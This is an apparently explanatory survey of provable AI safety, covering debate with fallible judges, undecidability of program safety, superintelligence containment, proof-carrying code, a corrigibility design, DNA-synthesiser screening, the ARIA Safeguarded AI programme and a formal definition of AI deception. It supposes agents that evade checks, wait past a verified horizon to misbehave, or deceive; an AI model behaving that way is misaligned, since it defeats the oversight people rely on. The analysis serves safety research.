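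A learner can make many more mistakes if the judge is sometimes wrong. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems on which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but on which every learner may make a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels lead to only about k extra mistakes when k is large. This theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that real judges' errors would have such large effects. Most of the earlier theorems treat the judge as the standard of truth, so they don't cover the effects of its errors.

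Chen and colleagues list further assumptions: training gives both systems the right incentives, the systems are equally capable, and one of them tells the truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even debaters who are honest and follow the rules can put information in the transcript that they should not disclose.

Experiments give debate some support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites studies with human and AI judges in which debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, where a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.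 An induction over ever more capable systems would need the success rate not to fall as that gap grows, or each overseer to improve along with the system it oversees.

These experiments measure whether judges reach the right verdict, not whether the theorems' conditions hold. No published work appears to test whether the arguments AI systems give in practice are stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training language models with their protocol to future work.

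## A general test for whether any program is safe

No test can take the code of an arbitrary program and always finish with the correct answer, "safe" or "unsafe". With such a test, an agent that may replace its own program could avoid relying on its successors' proofs.

### Reducing safety to the halting problem

Suppose the test exists for the rule that a program must never spend more than 10. Take any program M and build a new program that does two things:

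1. It runs M in a simulation, so that nothing M does affects the outside world.
2. If M finishes, it spends 11.

The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes, so we could use the test to determine whether any program M ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

To see why no program can solve the halting problem, suppose that a program H does. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program N and uses H to check whether N finishes when given its own code. G runs for ever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". Now suppose G is given its own code. If H outputs "yes", meaning that G finishes, G runs for ever. If H outputs "no", meaning that G runs for ever, G finishes, so H is wrong in both cases.

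*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which M searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. The program does the forbidden thing if M finds one, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, although mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

### Rice's theorem and its scope

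Rice generalised this result in 1953. His theorem covers properties of the function a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open:

- **Properties of the code.** A test can easily decide whether a program contains a purchase command. A program without one is safe if it has no other way to spend money.
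- **Tests that may abstain.** A test can be right every time it gives a verdict if it may also answer "don't know".
- **Limited memory.** A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself for ever, so a test can eventually settle the question.

Pérez-Acle also asks which verdicts a procedure could at least confirm, if it may run for ever on the programs it never accepts:

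| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never do the forbidden thing | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |

If a program ever takes a forbidden action, running it will eventually reveal that, but no finite run can show that a program will answer every future request. Suppose a program responds to request number n by simulating another program, M, for n steps. It answers if M is still running and goes into an endless loop if M has finished. The program answers every request if and only if M never finishes, and no procedure can confirm this for every M that never finishes.

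A time limit makes all three rules decidable, because a test can run the program until the limit. But no test that is always right can be much faster, because a program could run the test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicts. If the test finishes well before the limit, the program still has time to do this. Pérez-Acle shows that, on a computer that can simulate programs efficiently, every correct test takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the limit on some short program.

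Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those whose status he could establish. This result offers little reassurance about programs written by an AI system that is trying to get past the test.

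### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting argument to a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They assume the system contains a program that can run every program a universal computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating that program to find out whether it does harm, and they show that this is impossible in general. The paper received wide press attention when a journal published it in 2021.

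*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that a developer needs to verify one particular program, not all programs. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints one sentence and stops is completely predictable, and engineers can write much larger programs in ways that make them easier to verify.

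The reply also suggests that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. This is less convincing now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code. However, a safety proof can allow for arbitrary programs, just as the PocketFlow proof allowed for any model. If a framework controls every payment and refuses any that would take spending above 10, nobody has to decide whether the program inside it would be safe on its own, and the impossibility theorem applies only to that decision.

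### Programs and answers that come with proofs

In George Necula's proof-carrying code, introduced in 1997, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program follows the receiver's safety rule, and the receiver runs a proof checker. The checker always finishes because it only has to check the proof it was given.

For the shopping agent, the supplier would attach the invariant "s + p ≤ 10 and p ≥ 0", and the receiver would check initiation, consecution and safety. A supplier could not attach a proof to the Goldbach program without first proving the conjecture, so the receiver would reject the program. Such a receiver rejects some safe programs but never accepts an unsafe one.

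Pérez-Acle describes exactly when this is good enough. Let O be the set of programs a gatekeeper is obliged to accept, A the set it does accept, and P the set of safe programs. The gatekeeper needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Here, P is the set of safe programs and O is the set of programs a gatekeeper must accept. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can accept everything in O and nothing outside P exactly when some decidable set A contains O and lies within P. If O contains every safe program, A must equal P, which is undecidable. If O contains only programs written in a style that a checker can handle, the gatekeeper can accept all of them and still reject every unsafe program. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating-system kernel. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe.

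A model can also attach a proof to a single answer. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on this idea, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum. Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It can support the claim with three equations:

- 1,071 = 51 × 21
- 462 = 22 × 21
- 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071

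The first two equations show that 21 divides both numbers. The last shows that any number that divides both must also divide 21, so no common divisor is larger. The user can check this without knowing how the model works. This proof doesn't cover the model's next answer, but that answer can come with its own proof. The method needs a formal definition of a correct answer, which exists for divisors but not for career advice.

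### Does every true safety property have a proof?

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, has claimed that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that a system actually has. The theorem guarantees that a set of first-order axioms can prove every statement that is true in all models of the axioms, meaning all mathematical structures in which the axioms are true. It does not guarantee a proof of a statement that is true in the structure we intended but false in another model.

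The usual first-order axioms of arithmetic have unintended models, which contain all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also "non-standard" numbers larger than every ordinary one. The statement "for every number t, the program has not overspent by step t" may be true for all ordinary numbers but false in a model where the program overspends at a non-standard step. No real run reaches that step, so the program is safe, but the axioms do not prove the statement.

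Second-order logic, which also allows statements about all sets of numbers, can exclude the non-standard numbers. But it has no proof system that is both sound and complete, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out.

Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program, q, that a proof system T cannot prove safe. T can be any system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can check. The program searches through all possible proofs in T for one that shows q is safe, and spends 11 if it finds one. That would put q over the limit, so T would have proved a false statement. No such proof can therefore exist, and q is safe because it searches forever and never spends the 11.

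This argument proves that q is safe, but it assumes that T is sound. T cannot prove its own soundness, for the same reason that agents face the Löbian obstacle. A stronger system that includes the soundness of T as an axiom can prove that q is safe, but there is a similar safe program that the stronger system cannot prove safe.

The set of states q can reach is an inductive invariant, as it is for every safe system, but T cannot prove that this set contains no bad state.

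A proof must exist in several important cases:

- **Violations.** If a program overspends, the record of its run up to that point is a proof.
- **Finite checks.** If a system has finitely many states and possible inputs, or the property covers a fixed number of steps with finitely many possible inputs, checking every case gives a proof.
- **Complete theories.** Some axioms settle every statement in their language. Tarski showed this for the real numbers with addition, multiplication and inequalities. If polynomials describe a machine and its safe set, there is therefore always a proof or a refutation of the claim that one step keeps the machine in the set.

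Omohundro's conclusion is therefore right for a precisely described computer with finite memory, but exhaustive checking is enough to establish it. The guaranteed proof may be far too long to use, since a megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 million possible states. Any proof of a claim about the physical world depends on axioms that describe the world, and those axioms may be wrong.

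### Impossibility theorems from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers draw broad conclusions about AI from arguments like these. The assumptions behind their theorems determine whether those theorems restrict a developer who can choose a verifiable design.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how hard data is to compress. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Here x records an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. If a proof system is sound, can express the relevant statements and has proofs that a computer can list, then for every large enough n, it cannot prove "x complies with the policy and K(x) > n" for any x.

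If a statement of the form K(x) > n had a proof, a program could search for the proof and print x. The program would need only a fixed amount of code and about log n bits to specify n, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

The argument doesn't depend on the part about compliance. Chaitin showed in 1974 that "K(x) > n" is unprovable by itself for large n, so combining it with any other claim also gives an unprovable statement. This doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify every compliant record of high complexity. Suppose the policy is that the first bit of the output must be 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, including many that are very hard to compress, and a checker can confirm that each one complies by reading a single bit. The theorem therefore does not limit proofs of compliance.

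Gumbau Mezquita's main theorem about self-modifying systems has more substance. Let P be a property of the function a program computes, and let Φ be a computable procedure that turns any program into its successor. The theorem assumes that:

- some programs have P, but a program that never gives any output does not;
- if two programs compute the same function, so do their successors;
- Φ turns at least one program with P into one without it, and turns the program that never gives any output into another program without P.

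Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its status, meaning that the program and its successor both have P or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the set of programs whose status Φ preserves.

A developer can design a procedure that the theorem does not cover. The theorem assumes that Φ sometimes makes a safe program unsafe, but some procedures never do. It also assumes that Φ treats programs that compute the same function alike, even if their code differs. A procedure that accepts a new program only if it carries a valid proof does not meet this condition, because two programs may behave identically when only one of them has a proof.

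Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify a system's lasting safety unless its behaviour has stopped changing. The shopping agent is a counterexample if its budget check is fixed and controls every payment. The agent can then keep changing how it chooses purchases without ever overspending. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists restricting Φ or P as the remedy for this theorem.

Another of his theorems covers verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage. If such a verifier approves every program that behaves correctly on those inputs, there is a sequence of programs that it always approves, even though each one misbehaves on inputs it did not observe. The theorem limits what testing can show, but it does not apply to a verifier that proves something from the code.

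*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a test for whether a modified agent is better than the current one. It describes its first theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the test on itself and is good if the test rejects it but bad if the test accepts it, so the test is wrong either way. A developer can safely reject this candidate, but misses an improvement by doing so.

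Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- **Safe.** It never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- **Trusted.** People assume that it is safe.
- **AGI.** It has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, a program queries the system A about whether the program itself always finishes. If A answers "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. If A is safe, it cannot answer "yes", because that answer would be false, so the program stops. People who assume that A is safe can prove that the program stops, but A can never give the correct answer.

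Under the definition of AGI, a single failure of this kind is enough to disqualify a system as AGI. But a developer loses little if a system does not verify a program built to contradict it, and a different trusted system could still verify that program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the three properties may be compatible under looser definitions.

### Accepting correction, with and without a time limit

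An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that a particular design is corrigible, and that no test can tell for every agent whether it is corrigible.

In the basic version, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off. It maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

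| Score | Range | Weight in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | 1 if it waits, −1 if not | 7 |
| Keeping the off switch available | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Telling the truth | 1 if it does, −1 if not | 4 |
| Avoiding side effects | −1 to 0 | 3 |
| Doing the task well | −1 to 1 | 1 |

These example weights satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting never affects the off switch, so an assistant that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, causes the worst side effects and fails at the task. An assistant that does not wait scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The best policy therefore always waits. Similar comparisons show that the best policy also tells the truth and avoids side effects, as the scores define them.

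The proof covers an assistant that maximises the sum exactly. If training achieves this only approximately, Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by Cε, where ε is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned total score. With the example weights, C is about 2.3, so ε = 0.01 gives a failure probability of at most 2.3 per cent. But the largest error is taken over every possible situation, and no current method can bound it for a large language model.

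The guarantee also weakens quickly over several rounds. If the assistant gives each round a quarter of the weight of the previous one, the bound for ten rounds contains an extra factor of about 350,000, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

Nayebi then considers an agent that an attacker may have modified in any way. No algorithm can decide, for every such agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof again reduces from the halting problem, using an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given program finishes.

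The question becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps and each step has finitely many possible outcomes that a computer can list, because a computer can then check every possible run. Nayebi also claims that a randomised algorithm can answer the question quickly. This is doubtful because the definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, and sampling can only show that violations are rare. For example, an agent that tosses 40 coins and misbehaves only if all of them land heads does so about once in a trillion runs, so sampling would almost certainly miss it. An agent could also guess a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle and misbehave only if the guess was right, so a fast exact test would solve an NP-complete problem.

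A guarantee for 1,000 steps also doesn't cover step 1,001, and an attacker could program the agent to wait until then. A proof by induction can cover every step when developers choose the system they verify. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to a class of agents for which safety is decidable, but they could restrict only the framework around an agent and leave the model inside it unrestricted.

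## A DNA synthesiser that must never make a pathogen

A DNA synthesiser joins the four building blocks of DNA, written A, C, G and T, in the order a customer specifies. Researchers need these machines, but someone could use one to make the DNA of a dangerous virus. The synthesiser has become a standard example in the debate over provably safe AI because the harm happens in the physical world, after the molecules have left the machine.

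### Three rules for one machine

Let L be a list of forbidden sequences. People who ask for a safe synthesiser may have any of these rules in mind:

- **List rule.** The machine makes no sequence on L.
- **Similarity rule.** The machine makes no sequence that is close to one on L, according to a stated measure.
- **Disease rule.** The machine makes nothing that can cause serious disease.

Engineers could prove the list rule for the control program in the same way as the rule about approved payments. The program checks each order against L before adding it to the production queue, and the invariant is that every sequence in the queue has passed the check. The proof covers any series of orders, including orders from an AI system trying to get round the check.

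However, a sequence that differs from a listed one by a single letter is not on the list. The similarity rule addresses this by measuring distance, for example the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. For a made-up sequence of ten letters and a limit of two differences, the rule forbids 436 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. The proof must also show that the program calculates the distance correctly. If a neural network scores the similarity instead, the proof can still show that the machine never makes a sequence with a score above the limit, whatever the network has learned.

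To extend either proof from the program to the whole machine, engineers need a model of its electronics and chemistry. They must prove that the machine joins the letters the program sends, and that nobody can operate it without the program. Both claims are about the device, so proving them requires no knowledge of disease.

The disease rule does require such knowledge, because it depends on what the DNA does in cells and bodies and on how people use it. Software has the same difficulty. A proof that attackers cannot break into a program covers that program, but a proof that the program can never damage another computer would have to cover that computer's bugs too.

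The similarity rule would imply the disease rule if every sequence that can cause serious disease were close to one on L. That is a claim about biology, which no proof about the machine can establish. A machine that makes nothing satisfies the disease rule without any assumptions about biology, but it is useless. A machine that makes only sequences on an approved list is more useful, and experts could check each one, but it would refuse every new sequence a researcher needed.

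### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a narrow and a broad version of the synthesiser. The narrow version, which corresponds to the list rule or the similarity rule, is a machine that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". They include it among the useful tasks that need no complex specification. The broad version corresponds to the disease rule with a probability attached. They propose an AI system that screens sequences for any that people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. It would use a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a cautious limit.

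Their framework grades each of its three components by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Some levels in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
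| Specification (0–7) | None | 2: a rule in ordinary language that an AI system interprets; 3: a hand-written formal rule for a limited property; 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests; 6: a search that would eventually cover every input if it ran for ever; 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure | The same limit, with a proof short enough for people to check |

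Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. They note that one system can combine levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors with a weaker model of society.

For the list and similarity rules, a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier are enough. The proof about the control program holds whatever the biology is, so it needs no model of biology. The disease rule needs a far more comprehensive specification. It also needs a world model that covers disease, and biologists could not currently supply one much above level 3.

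### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for physical guarantees

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for proofs about physical machines, mainly for security. Omohundro expects attackers to become much more powerful over the next decade as AI improves. A proof can cover every attacker of a specified kind, however clever. Omohundro also expects AI systems to make proofs easy to produce, and he wants infrastructure to refuse any request from an AI system that lacks a proof that it obeys the rules.

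Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with proofs about simple physical parts, such as sensors and memory chips, and combine them into proofs about larger machines. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe the proposal, some parts would erase their secret keys if tampered with. The world model would consist of simplified models, each proved to be consistent with the laws of physics. Omohundro argues that physicists already know the laws that govern everything in ordinary experience. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that current physics is accurate enough, but warn that building and verifying such models would take an immense amount of computation.

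### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. He gives five reasons:

1. **Proofs are about symbols.** A proof about a physical system is really about a model of it, and such models are approximations. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.
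2. **The worst threats are too complex to model.** Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require a simulation of the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
3. **The data are missing.** A simulation also needs to know the starting state of whatever it simulates. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.
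4. **AI will help too late.** AI systems are getting better at finding proofs, but there is much less evidence that they can supply the missing models and data. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on these, so Dickson doubts that AI systems at the level of human experts would be enough.
5. **Buyers cannot check the proof against the machine.** Even with a valid proof, a buyer would have to inspect the circuits, software and wiring to know that the synthesiser on the bench is the one in the proof.

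The second and third reasons are strong objections to proving the disease rule, but they do not apply to the list rule or the similarity rule, because neither requires simulating a body.

Events since then partly support the fourth reason. AI systems wrote the proofs about Signal's code within weeks, but nothing comparable has happened in disease modelling.

Hardware that erases its keys after tampering would partly address the fifth reason, because if a machine could still use its key, that would be evidence that nobody had altered it. But the claim that tampering always erases the key is itself about physical hardware.

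### Verifiable designs and conservative models

Omohundro replies that engineers do not have to verify whatever machines happen to exist, because they can design machines to be verifiable. He also denies that a proof about a physical system requires a simulation, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and speed v, and the spring has stiffness k, the energy is

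E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Without friction or outside forces, E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, |x| can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 100 newtons per metre and E is at most 0.5 joules, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point, whatever its starting position and speed.

This is a good answer to the claim that every physical guarantee needs a detailed simulation and complete data. It helps much less with disease, because nobody knows of a simple quantity, like the spring's energy, that distinguishes harmless DNA from dangerous DNA.

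*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the framework paper's co-authors, argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, meaning it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot.

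A model of this kind is easy to build if it can be as cautious as we like. For the synthesiser, the assumption that any sequence might cause disease is sound, but it forbids every order. It is hard to find an assumption that is sound and permissive enough to be useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thinks it is absurd to claim that this is feasible. The approved list is sound if the experts are right about every item, but nobody has shown how to extend it to new sequences while keeping it sound.

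The same commenter argues that the framework's plan to monitor systems after deployment would be pointless if there were a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. In the steering example, a backup controller could then take over. A synthesiser can simply stop. But if the model wrongly classifies a disease-causing sequence as harmless, the first sign of the error may be a sick person, and stopping the machine would then be too late.

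### Does a world model only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library that about a million developers use. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he considers three ways formal verification might make AI safe.

The most direct approach is to verify the AI model itself. Hatfield-Dodds considers this hopeless because model size and rounding in the models' arithmetic already limit neural-network verifiers. This objection largely doesn't apply to the guaranteed safe AI framework, because its verifier can check an AI system's outputs without examining the system's internals.

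He argues that the framework itself moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He says that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

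Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. This second argument is not convincing for the synthesiser, because an attacker needs to predict the effect of one sequence, while a proof of the disease rule has to cover every sequence the machine might make.

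Moving the problem can still be worthwhile if it makes the problem easier. The similarity rule replaces a question about an AI system's billions of parameters with questions about a list and a distance, which biologists can examine. For the disease rule, the new question is as hard as the old one, so Hatfield-Dodds's criticism still applies.

The third approach he considers is to use AI to write verified software and to rely on that software instead of general AI systems. He supports writing such software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety, because machine learning will outperform explicit programs at many tasks. He also notes that a short program can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly prompting it for the next action. He concludes, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that verification should be used alongside other methods.

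### A probability bound over a family of environments

Dickson describes supporters of the framework as seeking proofs that physical AI systems will never fail. Martinez Suñe replies that a safety specification may itself contain probabilities, so the framework does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the first thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), sets out a guarantee of this kind:

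for every C in I, the probability that the system behaves unsafely in C is at most p.

I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions for the environment the system will operate in. The bound has to hold separately for each member, so it doesn't require anyone to know which one is real or how likely each is.

Suppose a synthesiser handles 10,000 orders a year. In a given environment, each order is malicious with probability q, and the check misses a malicious order with probability m. If the orders are independent, the probability that at least one malicious order gets through during the year is

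1 − (1 − qm)^10,000.

Let I contain every environment in which q is at most 1 in 10,000 and m is at most 1 in 1,000. The probability rises with both q and m, so we can prove the bound for all the infinitely many environments in I by checking only the largest values of each, which give just under 0.1 per cent.

If an organised group sends so many orders that one in ten is malicious, the probability that a malicious order gets through is about 63 per cent. The theorem is still true but does not apply, because this environment is outside I.

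If there is a 5 per cent chance that the true environment is outside I, the total risk could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent. Almost all of this comes from the chance that I is too narrow, which no proof can reduce. Widening I reduces that chance but raises p. If the set I included every possible environment, p would be close to 100 per cent.

Dalrymple proposes monitoring whether incoming data still fit the world model. This monitoring would work well for q. If one order in ten were malicious, the check would reject about ten of the first hundred orders, compared with about one a year at the highest rate in I. Monitoring would not work for m, because a malicious order that the check misses looks like any other order. The limit on m has to come from tests on sequences that biologists already know to be dangerous, so it may be wrong for new ones.

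Dickson objects that such figures are much less valuable than a guarantee that the machine will never make a dangerous pathogen. The strength of this objection depends on the number of machines and the damage one failure could do. A thousand synthesisers that each just met the 0.1 per cent limit would together let through about one malicious order a year, which would be unacceptable if that order could start a pandemic.

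Dalrymple also gives a specification that counts only the harm an AI system causes. There must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. This leaves a loophole for the synthesiser. If the customer could have bought the same DNA elsewhere, the victim would have come to harm anyway, so the harm would not count.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

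ARIA set out to test the framework in practice. It backed the programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards*. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only within agreed limits:

1. AI systems would help experts to write a world model and a safety specification, and people would audit every change.
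2. Other AI systems would search for a proof that the system to be deployed met the probability bound. The proof could use certificates such as barrier functions.
3. A training process would adapt a powerful AI model until such a proof could be found.
4. A formally verified checker would examine the proof, and the system would go into use only if the proof passed.

Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be in areas that scientists already understood well and could measure, and where small differences in starting conditions did not make prediction impossible. His examples included electricity grids and supply chains. The disease rule does not meet these criteria, so success with an electricity grid would not have shown that the rule could be proved. A later version of his thesis also accepted weaker guarantees, based on estimates that become correct only as computing time grows without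 limit.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

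Nora Ammann, by then the programme director, published the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She writes that the rapid progress of AI led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. She adds that international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Ammann sees an urgent need. She cites the verified software that resisted DARPA's attackers.

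These reasons concern timing and politics. ARIA did not report trying and failing to build an accurate world model of a physical system, so the change is not evidence that the original idea cannot work. But neither document describes a working gatekeeper for a physical system, so Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's objections remain unanswered. Both critics accept that verification is useful for software and would have recommended the move to cybersecurity, but the move is also consistent with Dalrymple's explanation that results come faster in information technology and that AI may soon change society.

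Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices before the programme ends in 2027. Like the team that verified Signal's code, she expects specifications and assumptions to need the most careful human attention. She also considers Dickson's fifth limitation, how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question, an open problem.

Ammann suggests that in sciences with uncertain causes, such as epidemiology, it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model of disease could help experts find contradictions in their assumptions and decide which sequences to put on L. But it could still classify a dangerous new sequence as harmless, and a synthesiser that relied on it would then make that sequence without violating any proved property.

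## An assistant that must be honest and do no harm

The disease rule for the DNA synthesiser was hard to prove because nobody can predict which sequences cause disease, although people largely agree on what a serious disease is. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, answers questions on almost any subject. People want it to be honest and harmless, but they have no precise, shared definition of either word.

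Suppose a nurse tells an assistant that her manager shouts at her and that she has four months of savings, then asks whether she should leave her job. The assistant's developers want a formal rule that permits good answers and forbids dishonest or harmful ones.

### Five drafts of a rule

| Draft rule | Something acceptable that it forbids | Something bad that it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Every factual statement in the reply is true | A careful estimate that turns out to be wrong | A list of true reasons to resign that leaves out every reason to stay |
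| The reply has no effect on the user's decision | Any useful advice | A lie that happens not to change her mind |
| A year later, the user is no worse off than she is today | Good advice followed by bad luck | Advice to stay, when leaving would have been far better |
| The assistant never gives advice that it believes to be harmful | Advice to leave a dangerous job at some financial cost, if that cost counts as harm | Careless advice about which it has no belief |
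| The assistant always refers the user to a careers adviser | The answer to a simple question about notice periods | Giving no help to someone in immediate danger at work |

Fixing one fault often creates another. We could add a requirement to the first draft that the reply include every relevant fact. Someone would then have to define "relevant", and a reply containing everything that might matter would be too long to use.

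The fourth draft avoids predicting the nurse's future, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verifying it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from an AI system, which is difficult when nobody understands the system's internals. They also suggest defining safety for a whole system when its parts are hard to specify. This works for a self-driving car, because "no collisions" is easier to define than "recognises every pedestrian correctly". It helps less with the nurse, because the outcome for the whole system is how her life goes.

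A developer could use a measurable substitute, such as whether the nurse reports being satisfied a month later. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may match people's judgements of harm in normal use but stop matching them once a system optimises for it. An assistant trained to raise this score might learn to lower people's expectations, or to recommend whatever feels good for a month.

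Four separate difficulties lie behind these failures:

- **Meanings and mental states.** Whether a reply is honest depends on how the nurse will understand it and on what the assistant believes and intends.
- **Comparison.** Whether advice harms her depends on what would have happened without it.
- **Disagreement.** People differ about how much risk is acceptable, and about how to weigh the nurse's interests against those of her family and patients.
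- **New situations.** Any list of cases will omit some that come up later.

### A formal definition of deception

Researchers have written formal definitions for some of these ideas. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate one that Ward and others developed for structural causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and players' decisions affect one another and the players' rewards. The definition uses only behaviour, including how the players would behave if things were different:

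- **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends to cause an outcome if it chose its policy for the sake of that outcome. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be willing to switch to a given alternative policy.
- **Deception.** S deceives T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the statement, the statement is false, and S does not believe it.

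In the paper's war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S defends or retreats, and T, who sees only this choice, decides whether to attack. S earns 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T wants to attack only if S is weak.

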